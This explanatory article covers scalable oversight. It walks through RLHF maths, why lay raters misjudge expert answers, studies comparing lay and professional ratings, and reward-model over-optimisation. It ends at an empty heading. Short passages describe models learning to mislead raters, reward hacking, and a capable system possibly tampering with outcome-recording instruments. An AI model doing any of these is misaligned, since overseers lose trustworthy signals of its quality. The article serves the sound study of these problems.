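# Scalable oversight when human raters lack expertise in the domain a model is trained on

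## How human ratings train a model, and what scalable oversight means

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems at tasks people cannot judge well without help. The need for it comes from how developers train language models, the programs behind chat assistants. A model first learns to continue text, most of it from the internet. Developers then use judgments from people, called raters, to make the model more likely to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. A rater who knows the subject can often tell a sound answer from a plausible mistake, but one who does not must rely on cues such as tone or apparent thoroughness. Those less informed ratings still go into the training data.

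The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model to produce answers that a learned predictor of human ratings scores highly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. Their raters were contractors who read a description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and typically chose between them within three to five seconds. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. The raters were "non-expert", in the abstract's term, but this hardly mattered for the backflip because anyone can see whether a figure has landed on its feet.

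### The training loop

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early description of this loop for language models. It describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which was better at following instructions. Contractors first wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. Raters then ranked between four and nine sampled answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The developers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts, as a single number, how highly raters would place an answer to a given prompt. Finally, they adjusted the policy, which is the model in training, viewed as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Reinforcement learning shifted those probabilities toward answers with high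 predicted ratings. The 31,000 prompts for this step had no human labels, so the reward model's predictions replaced human ratings throughout. Developers can then sample answers from the improved policy, collect new comparisons and repeat the process.

The comparisons reach the reward model through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

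Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model gives them, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. If the scores are equal, P is one half. If A scores 1 point higher than B, P is 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, P is 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate how often one beats the other. Training sets the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps between scores affect the probabilities, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing, and one of two bad answers will still score higher than the other.

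The formula contains no term for whether A is correct. It allows only for random error, treating the choice between two answers with close scores as nearly random. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater responds at random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. Neither allowance helps when most raters prefer the same wrong answer, because the reward model then learns their preference quite accurately and scores the wrong answer higher.

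If the policy simply chased the highest score, it would drift toward whatever answers the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons: the reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from, and an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. With the penalty in place, the best attainable policy has an exact form:

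π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is an answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the trained policy produces y, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model produces it, and r(x,y) is the score. The positive number β sets the weight of the penalty. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The trained policy's probability for each answer is therefore the starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score.

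The proof rearranges the quantity that training maximises, which is the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers is from the starting model's. The result is β log Z(x), which does not depend on the policy, minus β times the divergence between the policy and the distribution just given. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the quantity is largest when the policy equals that distribution.

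Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting model gives A a probability of 20% and B 80%, but raters prefer A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of 1. Training raises the probability of A to 40% with β at 1, to 65% with β at 0.5, and to more than 99.9% with β at 0.1. A moderate majority among raters can therefore become near-certainty in the policy, whether or not the majority was right.

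Developers cannot sum over all possible answers to a real prompt, so they approach this optimum by sampling answers, scoring them and making small adjustments to the policy, usually with an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO). Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can also skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert groups this method and its descendants as direct alignment algorithms. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers these methods but still teaches the pipeline of comparisons, reward model and penalised update as the standard one. With either method, everything the policy learns at this stage about which answer is better comes from the raters' choices.

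### Tasks with an automatic check and tasks without one

Reinforcement learning does not require human raters. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that direct preference optimization can learn only from preference data, whereas methods such as PPO accept any reward, including one that a program verifies. For example, a program can apply the rules of Go to determine who won, or run code against tests and count the passes. Where such a check exists, a model can become better at the task than the people who set up its training. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made this point in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra wrote that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, probably plays moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. This did not harm its training, because the reward depended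 only on whether it won or lost.

Cotra calls tasks without an adequate signal of this kind "fuzzy". Giving advice, summarising research and writing a story are all fuzzy, and much of what people want from a language model is work of this sort. Contractors who sorted the prompts in the InstructGPT data classed about 57% as open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% as classification or question answering, which are easier to score automatically. Tasks that aren't matters of taste can also lack an automatic check. Some answers to a patient's question about chest pain are better than others, and some are dangerous, but no program can run an answer and report the result. The developer must either wait to see what happens to the patient or rely on someone's judgment.

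### Where the problem got its name

The term "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper uses it for cases where a designer can evaluate what the system should do, but it is impractical to do so often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside a stray cellphone. The real objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that after every practice run, so training has to rely on signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, and a robot can do well on visible dirt by hiding the mess under a rug. One remedy the paper discusses at length is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the learner receives its true reward on only a small fraction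 of runs and has to learn which of the easier signals predict it on the others.

All of this assumes that an inspection gives the right result when someone carries it out. The 2016 problem is that inspections cost too much to carry out often.

Cotra dropped that assumption. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and it seemed to her capable of giving better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. By default it didn't give that advice, because it tended to continue a prompt as a random internet user would. She asked how people who understand less about illness than GPT-3 could get it to give "the best health advice it can give", and how they could tell whether they had succeeded. She had in mind workers hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Her belief that GPT-3 could give such advice was an intuition, backed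 by what she called suggestive evidence, but the same question arises for any model that knows more than its raters. To study it, she proposed sandwiching, an experiment in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do and experts check the result.

Later definitions follow Cotra's version of the problem. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use the term for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, includes both concerns, naming the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behaviour as the two practical challenges. The research has had limited publicly known effect on practice so far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios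 but no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Three reasons a rater fails

In both versions of the problem, raters get things wrong, but for different reasons. A rater may have too little time or knowledge, or no human may know the answer.

The two tasks in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues separate a lack of time from a lack of knowledge. In one, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a short story of some 5,000 words. Any educated reader of English could answer them given the 15 to 30 minutes it takes to read the story. The other task consisted of exam questions, many of them on specialised subjects. Extra time on a pharmacology question, for example, is little help to someone who has never studied pharmacology.

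If raters lack time, a developer can pay for longer checks or concentrate the checks on the answers that matter most. If raters lack knowledge, the developer needs either a domain expert (a person qualified in the field of the question) or a way to help non-expert raters, who lack the training to judge unaided whether an answer in that field is correct. When an answer lies beyond all human knowledge, the developer can't hire anyone better qualified, and nobody can confirm that the help worked. Cotra's example was a model that picks stocks better than every human analyst. Developers could wait a year to see which shares rose, and she thought this useful for research. But she found it frightening as a permanent basis for training, because a sufficiently capable system might interfere with the instruments that record the outcomes.

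Whether a rater lacks expertise or only time depends on the rater as much as on the question. Most people could not judge a proposed drug dose for a patient with failing kidneys, even if they had an afternoon to do it. A pharmacist could judge it in ten minutes with the patient's records, but might get it wrong if allowed only thirty seconds per answer.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) class mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, but they count the inability to evaluate hard tasks, even with perfect information and extended time, as a fundamental limit of RLHF. This puts questions a layperson cannot judge, such as those in chemistry, in the same class as superhuman answers that no human can judge. The two are very different for anyone training a model on chemistry, because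 a chemist can replace the layperson and RLHF can continue as before.

One of their examples does not fit neatly under either lack of time or lack of knowledge. They cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which raters with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Checking summaries of ordinary passages requires no specialist training. Perhaps the raters did not use the time they had. Casper and colleagues observe that paying raters per example rewards cutting corners. Some errors may also be hard for anyone to notice.

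The share of answers that people can judge will probably shrink. Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind the 2017 experiments, argued in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that models take on harder tasks as AI progresses, but people do not become able to reliably evaluate harder tasks. He expected RLHF to start failing roughly when the tasks become too hard for people to evaluate.

Early RLHF projects hired generalists, so raters lacked specialist knowledge from the start. Ouyang and colleagues recruited about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They screened applicants for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting potentially harmful outputs. They do not list knowledge of medicine, law or chemistry as an aim of the screening, though customers could ask about any of these. The contractors agreed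 with one another in about 73% of comparisons, which the researchers considered quite high for such a complex task. But agreement doesn't show that the ratings were correct, because two people with the same gap in their knowledge of chemistry can easily agree on a wrong answer. Laboratories now also hire physicians, lawyers and other specialists as raters.

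## Why raters without domain knowledge misjudge answers

To choose the better of two answers, raters consider whether each answer is readable, whether it addresses the question, whether its facts are true, whether it omits anything vital, and how serious any error is. A non-expert can judge readability as well as anyone and can usually tell when an answer has missed the question. The other three checks require knowledge of the field. A rater who lacks it still has to give a rating, and that rating looks the same as one from somebody who made every check.

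### What a layperson can check

Raters can judge how readable an answer is without knowing the subject. A layperson may even judge the readability of advice to patients better than a physician, who no longer notices which words patients don't know.

Laypeople can mostly judge relevance too. Anyone can see that an answer about selling a house doesn't address a question about evicting a tenant. Relevance is harder to judge when people ask the wrong question. Someone who wants help wording a letter to a court may most need to know that the court accepts replies only on a particular form. A rater who doesn't know this would see a well-worded letter as a perfect answer.

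A lay rater can catch false statements about common knowledge, contradictions within an answer, and arithmetic errors. For any other claim, the rater must either trust it or look it up. A paragraph of legal advice can easily contain half a dozen claims, and a rater who looks up every one will finish far fewer ratings in an hour.

Omissions are even harder to notice, because a rater can only tell that a warning is missing if they already know that a complete answer would include it.

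The seriousness of an error matters most when both answers have faults. Suppose one answer gets the year of a statute wrong and the other gets a filing deadline wrong. A layperson sees one wrong date in each answer, but a lawyer knows that the wrong year is embarrassing and the wrong deadline can lose the case.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked dietitians and clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers in their own fields and to answer separate questions about qualities such as accuracy, clarity and professional standards. They recruited professionals because, they argue, laypeople may think critically but lack the depth of understanding that clinical judgments require. For example, an ordinary user may not recognise how important a particular dietary restriction is.

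Most rating tasks ask for a single overall verdict, though, so raters decide for themselves how much each check counts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tried to measure this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They collected 900 texts, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as going off topic, repeating itself or stating something false. A different group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misreporting material from the prompt lowered it much less.

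Noise in the error marks may explain part of that result. The crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind, and a regression tends to underestimate the effect of noisy marks. Even so, we would expect a low weight if raters mostly score what they can see without looking anything up.

Hosking and colleagues also found that raters have trouble judging different kinds of error separately. As an attention test, they included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly scored these lower than the answer beside them more than 97% of the time. But they also marked them as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, though neither depends on which prompt an answer appears under. The researchers suspect that raters form an early impression of an answer, which then influences their other judgments. If so, a non-expert's accuracy score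 may reflect that impression even when accuracy is rated separately.

### Three answers that look right

The following three invented examples, from chemistry, law and medicine, show how the same answer can pass one check and fail another, and when a web search would help.

Suppose a student asks what forms when propene, a gas with three carbon atoms, reacts with water in the presence of an acid. A model answers that the product is propan-1-ol, an alcohol with its oxygen on an end carbon, because water attaches where the molecule is less crowded. The correct product is propan-2-ol, or rubbing alcohol, which has its oxygen on the middle carbon.

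A layperson sees a definite answer with a reason that sounds physical. A careful one might check that the atoms in the equation balance, but they would balance for either alcohol, since both have the formula C₃H₈O. A chemist spots the mistake at once, knowing that the acid first adds a hydrogen to the end carbon. This leaves a positive charge on the middle carbon, where the molecule can best stabilise it, and the water attaches there.

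The layperson could probably check the answer with a search, because this reaction is a standard textbook example. But they might find a page about hydroboration, a different procedure that does turn propene into propan-1-ol, and mistake it for confirmation. If the question were about a new molecule from a research laboratory, there might be no page to find.

Suppose a woman in Oregon sells furniture online and asks whether South Dakota can make her collect its sales tax. A model writes a short memo concluding that the state cannot, because she has no staff or premises there. The memo cites *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1992.

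The case is real and the memo describes it correctly. A layperson who has read about chatbots inventing cases might search for the name, find it and feel reassured. A tax lawyer would know that the Supreme Court overruled *Quill* in 2018, in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, and that a state can now require out-of-state sellers to collect its tax if they do enough business there.

*Quill* is famous enough that most recent pages about it mention the overruling, so a rater who searched for it and read past the confirmation that the case exists would find this out. But a free copy of an obscure decision may not show that a later court rejected it. Lawyers check this with a citator, a database that lists how later courts have treated each decision, but few laypeople have heard of citators.

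In the medical example, a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks what he can do about a sore knee. The model suggests rest, ice and a few days of ibuprofen, taken with food. It tells him to see a doctor if the swelling lasts more than a week.

Every sentence in this answer would be reasonable advice for most adults. A layperson is likely to find it careful, especially because it mentions food and seeing a doctor. A pharmacist sees warfarin in the question and ibuprofen in the answer, and knows that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. A rater could find the warning immediately by searching for both names, but would only do that after suspecting an interaction, and nothing in the answer gives them a reason to suspect one.

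Even a rater who thought to check a list of warfarin's interactions would still have to work out that this one makes the advice unsafe. The list is long, and many entries call only for closer monitoring.

In each case the missing information is public. A rater can look up the predicted product. They can also look up the cited case, but they have to think to check whether it is still good law. When an answer leaves out a warning, it contains nothing for the rater to look up.

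A trusted answer to compare against removes most of this difficulty. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which evaluates models on questions about statutes, two of the researchers independently marked answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had the official answers and the relevant legal documents, and considered specialist legal expertise unnecessary under those conditions. Their verdicts matched closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

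The official answer made the task manageable because raters could find omissions by comparing two texts, though the figure does not show that a lawyer would have agreed with them. But someone with legal knowledge had to write the official answer first, and developers often want ratings for questions that nobody has answered yet.

### How wording affects the verdict

Raters who can't check a claim can still react to how confidently it is stated. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed language models to answer either assertively, as if very knowledgeable about the topic, or with caution and uncertainty. Other instructions asked for complex or simple language. Crowdworkers who didn't see the instructions then marked errors in the resulting 1,500 texts.

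An assertive tone might change how many errors a text contains, as well as how many of them people notice. To separate the two effects, the researchers carefully marked a subset of 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and treated their marks as an estimate of the truth. Overall, the crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones.

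Crowdworkers and researchers disagreed especially clearly about the cautious texts. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in them than in texts written under no special instruction, even though the cautious texts were more accurate and the researchers found fewer errors in them. The researchers noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

The crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex texts as in simple ones, although the researchers found fewer in the complex texts.

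Crowdworkers also rated assertive texts higher for quality. The correlation between assertiveness and overall quality was 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. This does not prove that tone caused the higher ratings, since better answers may also sound more assured. The comparison of error marks is stronger evidence because it uses the researchers' own marks as a baseline, though they concede that these were not strictly unbiased.

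The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, so the crowdworkers needed time and patience to check them, but not specialist training. The experiment therefore shows that tone affects people who could have checked but often didn't. Tone seems likely to affect people at least as much when they can't check, though Hosking and colleagues did not test that.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found a similar weakness. The researchers trained smaller language models on answers from ChatGPT, hoping to reproduce its abilities cheaply. Crowdworkers rated the imitations as competitive with ChatGPT. But on automatic tests, the imitations closed little or none of the gap between the original small models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied answers covered heavily. The researchers concluded that the imitations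 had learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy, and that human raters could miss the difference.

The crowdworkers rated answers to a different set of questions from the one used in the automatic tests, so some of the imitation models' answers to the everyday requests that the crowdworkers saw may have been as good as ChatGPT's. The study is better evidence that lay ratings are a poor estimate of a model's general ability than that the raters misjudged any particular answer.

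In a more recent study, *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) collected answers to 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law from both GPT-4o and lawyers who specialised in the relevant area. Members of the public then read a mixture of the two sets of answers and rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice.

Among 50 people who did not know who had written each piece of advice, the model's advice averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' averaged 6.74. A repeat with 78 new participants gave averages of 7.08 and 6.82. The difference almost disappeared in a separate group of 50 who saw each piece of advice labelled with its source, with averages of 7.42 for the model and 7.30 for the lawyers. The labels apparently raised people's confidence in the lawyers more than in the model.

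One of the questions came from a homeowner whose local council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence. The model advised complying with the council to avoid a possible fine, and cited two planning statutes. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or is in a protected area, which suggests that the council may have no say. Both answers are fluent and cite legislation, so a layperson can only choose between them by how they read.

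Schneiders and colleagues did not check the accuracy of either set of answers, and no lawyers rated them, so we don't know how often members of the public who preferred the model's answer were choosing the worse advice. The experiment does show that people were fairly willing to act on legal advice without knowing who wrote it, with average ratings around 7 out of 9.

### Lay and professional ratings compared

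To find out whether laypeople misjudge specialist answers, researchers need professionals to rate the same answers. The comparisons described here cover medicine and emotional support but not chemistry, so the argument that laypeople misjudge chemistry answers relies on examples like the one about propene.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical queries. Five physicians and ten laypeople then rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5, without knowing which model wrote each one. The physicians rated medical accuracy and completeness, among other qualities. The laypeople rated how trustworthy each answer was, how easy it was to understand and whether it gave clear steps to take.

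| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Average completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Average trustworthiness (laypeople) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Correlation of lay trust with accuracy | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Correlation of lay trust with logical consistency | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Correlation of ease of understanding with accuracy | −0.37 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

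The ChatGPT answers that laypeople trusted more were no more accurate, according to physicians, than the ones they trusted less. The same was nearly true of Claude's answers, while laypeople's trust in Gemini's answers matched their accuracy moderately well. Laypeople also found ChatGPT's more accurate answers harder to understand, perhaps because accuracy required detail.

For both ChatGPT and Gemini, lay trust rose with the physicians' scores for logical consistency. This fits the division between checks that need domain knowledge and checks that don't, because a reader can often tell whether an argument is consistent without knowing whether its premises are true.

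Physicians and laypeople ranked the three models in the same order by average rating, so Afolabi and colleagues fairly describe the two groups' averages as "generally aligned". But the physicians rated the best model 0.54 points above the worst for accuracy, while the laypeople rated it only 0.15 points higher for trustworthiness. The averages also don't help someone decide whether to believe a particular answer.

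However, these correlations are imprecise because the study had only 30 answers per model. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.39 for ChatGPT's correlation of 0.03, and from about 0.14 to 0.71 for Gemini's 0.47. Because the intervals overlap, the study provides little evidence that people judge Gemini's answers more accurately than ChatGPT's.

Disagreement within each group also holds the correlations down. The reliability of the averaged ratings was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the laypeople, where 1 would mean no noise. A standard formula gives the highest correlation one should expect between two noisy measures, even if the opinions underneath them match perfectly:

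highest expected correlation = √(0.49 × 0.50) ≈ 0.49

This is only a rough ceiling, because the reliabilities cover all three models together. By this measure, Gemini's 0.47 is close to the best result the study could have produced, while ChatGPT's 0.03 is still low.

The two groups also answered different questions. The laypeople's instructions explained trustworthiness as whether an answer sounds reliable and believable, which a person can judge without knowing whether the advice is correct. The low correlations show that sounding believable was a poor guide to accuracy for two of the models, but not how well the laypeople would have done if asked to find medical errors.

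Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) came closer to giving both groups the same task in *What Users Cannot See*. They studied how an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, replied to people who had posted on Reddit about something upsetting, and when its replies went beyond comfort and endorsed the person's interpretation of events. If someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner and has obviously never cared about them, a reply can acknowledge that being let down hurts without agreeing that the friend never cared. Chi and colleagues worry that such agreement can reinforce a distressing belief while sounding supportive.

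Two annotators from a university counselling programme marked 60 replies for nine behaviours, three of which counted as endorsement. Ninety-four American adults recruited online used a version of the marking scheme adapted for laypeople. About three of them marked each reply, and the researchers took the majority view.

The lay majority caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that the two trained annotators agreed on (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%), compared with 86% of comforting behaviours. The model endorsed people's interpretations more often when the researchers told it to reply as a friend than as a therapist, but laypeople rated both kinds of reply about equally helpful overall.

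This is better evidence that laypeople overlook endorsement than a comparison of trust with accuracy would be, because the researchers told the laypeople what to look for. The trained annotators often disagreed about endorsement themselves, with a kappa of 0.40, but the 30 instances are the ones both annotators marked. They are presumably among the clearer cases, and the laypeople still missed 12 of them.

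Practice may explain part of the gap, since each trained annotator marked 60 replies while each layperson saw only three. Chi and colleagues point out that endorsement can be appropriate when somebody really has suffered unfair treatment.

Gaps can look larger than this in very small studies. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, tested whether a package of research procedures from their own company, AIPOCH, helped AI models plan a study of lung cancer treatment. Reviewers who knew biomedicine but did not specialize in this kind of analysis rated one model's plans 1.68 points higher on a seven-point scale when it used the package, while the two experts saw no improvement.

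This comparison is weak evidence on whether the package made the plans more impressive without making them better, a possibility Yao and colleagues raise. It rests on one plan written without the package and two written with it, and across the whole study, the experts' overall ratings showed no meaningful agreement with each other.

Professionals and the public sometimes prefer the same answers. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions from a website where licensed therapists reply in public, and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Then 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated the answers without being told that AI had written some of them. Both groups preferred the models' answers on every scale, including clarity, supportiveness and overall liking.

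The therapists also rated whether each answer was professionally acceptable, and they rated the models' answers higher on this measure as well. The therapist sample is small, and only three of its 18 comparisons meet the strict threshold that Wang and colleagues set to account for running so many tests. But all 18 favor the models' answers, so ignorance alone probably doesn't explain why the public preferred them.

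One explanation is that most of the scales measured qualities a layperson can judge. Rating clarity, relevance and respectful tone does not require clinical training, so there is little reason to expect the two groups to differ. The exception was professional acceptability, which was measured with a single broad question. The researchers also screened every answer for harmful content before the survey, which may have removed some of the errors a therapist would be most likely to catch.

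The therapists' answers may not have been a strong comparison either, because they came from a public forum. Wang and colleagues note that such answers may be worse than what the same professionals would offer their own patients. Despite the high ratings, about 70% of the therapists said they would be extremely unlikely to recommend a language model for the kind of advice people get in a psychotherapy session.

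In the same study, the public preferred the models' answers even though these contained more hedging words than the therapists' answers, which complicates the idea that people prefer confident wording. Length doesn't explain the pattern across studies either, because the models wrote more than the therapists in this study but less than the lawyers in the experiment by Schneiders and colleagues.

In both studies, though, the models' prose scored as harder to read than the professionals' on standard readability formulas. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that their participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. That can't be the whole explanation for the mental health answers, since people there rated the models' answers as clearer. Which features of a text persuade a layperson probably depends on the field and on the answer it is compared with. A developer who corrected only for assertive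 wording could still get ratings that reward some other feature unrelated to accuracy.

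## How rating errors become model behaviour

One mistaken rating has almost no effect on a model trained on tens of thousands of ratings. The effect of many mistaken ratings depends on whether they favour the same kind of answer. If some raters wrongly pick A over B and about as many wrongly pick B over A, the mistakes largely cancel out. Errors are systematic when they favour the same kind of answer across raters, as when the same confident wording misleads most of them. Collecting more ratings doesn't cancel out systematic errors, and training can make them larger.

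### A worked example

Suppose a patient's question has two possible answers. Answer A is correct but hedged, and answer B is wrong but confident. Experts prefer A 90% of the time, and non-experts prefer it 40% of the time.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two reward scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. The gap is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the experts and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 for the non-experts, so the reward model trained on non-expert ratings scores the wrong answer higher.

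Training then multiplies the policy's odds of A against B by exp(gap/β). If A and B start out equally likely and the penalty weight β is 0.2, the non-experts' ratings make A about 0.13 times as likely as B. The policy then gives B, the wrong answer, about 88% of the time, although 60% of the non-experts preferred it.

| Who rates | Share preferring A | Reward gap | Final probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
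| Experts | 90% | 2.20 | over 99.9% |
| Experts, with one rating in five made at random | 82% | 1.52 | over 99.9% |
| Non-experts | 40% | −0.41 | about 12% |
| 30% experts, 70% non-experts | 55% | 0.20 | about 73% |

When experts prefer response A to response B, random ratings pull the share preferring A toward 50% but never past it. The developer needs more ratings to measure the smaller gap between A and B precisely, but the trained policy is nearly the same as it would be with expert ratings alone.

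More ratings from the non-experts make things slightly worse, because they make the estimate of the wrong gap more precise. The chance that a majority happens to favour A is about 17% with ten ratings and below 2% with 100. With 100 ratings, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.81 to −0.01, so A could end up with anything from 2% to 49% of the probability. With 10,000 ratings, that range narrows to between 10% and 14%.

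Changing who gives the ratings does help. With these numbers, A takes the lead when experts supply more than a fifth of the ratings.

The example covers one pair of answers, but a reward model also has to score answers that no rater has seen. It must base those scores on features that correlated with high ratings elsewhere. Purely random rating errors don't correlate with any feature, so little of their effect carries over to new answers. But if raters favour assertive wording, as Hosking and colleagues found crowdworkers did, their errors correlate with a feature that is easy to detect in text on any subject. A reward model could learn this preference from medical questions and apply it to legal ones.

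### Optimising against an imperfect reward model

Training can reward the wrong thing even when raters make no mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The true reward is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer. The human reward is the verdict of real raters, usually working under time limits. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that verdict, typically a reward model's score. Systematic rater error makes the human reward differ from the true reward, and flaws in the reward model make the training reward differ from the human reward.

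Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of those flaws in the reward model. They needed more human ratings than they could afford, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 comparisons, always labelling the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one, and trained smaller reward models on most of them. Then they optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked how the gold score changed.

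The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score went on rising. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, the following curve fitted well:

R = d(a − bd)

Here R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The positive numbers a and b depend on the size of the smaller reward model and how much data it had. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, after which the policy is worse than the starting one. For reinforcement learning, the term in brackets becomes a − b log d, and the curve again rises and then falls.

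Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The penalty for moving away from the starting model acted like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

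They also worked out what would happen if a reward model's score were the true reward plus independent noise. Some of the optimisation would then go into selecting answers with lucky noise. If both parts follow normal distributions, the expected true gain is a fixed fraction of the apparent gain:

fraction = Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind can make progress slower than it looks, but it can't make the true reward fall. The gold score did fall, so some of the reward models' errors must have been of a different kind.

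Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, the gain grows roughly with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the permitted divergence, whichever is smaller. When the number of comparisons is the limit, raising it from 1,000 to a million therefore increases the gain by only about 41%. The same law holds when the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise, which lowers the guaranteed gain by a constant factor. In their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

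That proof supports the idea that random errors average out, but it assumes that the better an answer is, the more likely raters are to pick it. The non-experts in the worked example break this assumption because they pick the worse answer more often. Collecting more of their comparisons would bring the policy closer to what they like.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model, and that the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fits these cases too. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length.

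The simulated raters in these gold-model experiments had no systematic error, because the gold model's scores counted as the truth. With human raters, a policy can also raise the human reward without doing better at what that reward was meant to measure, which is a form of reward hacking.

### An experiment with human raters

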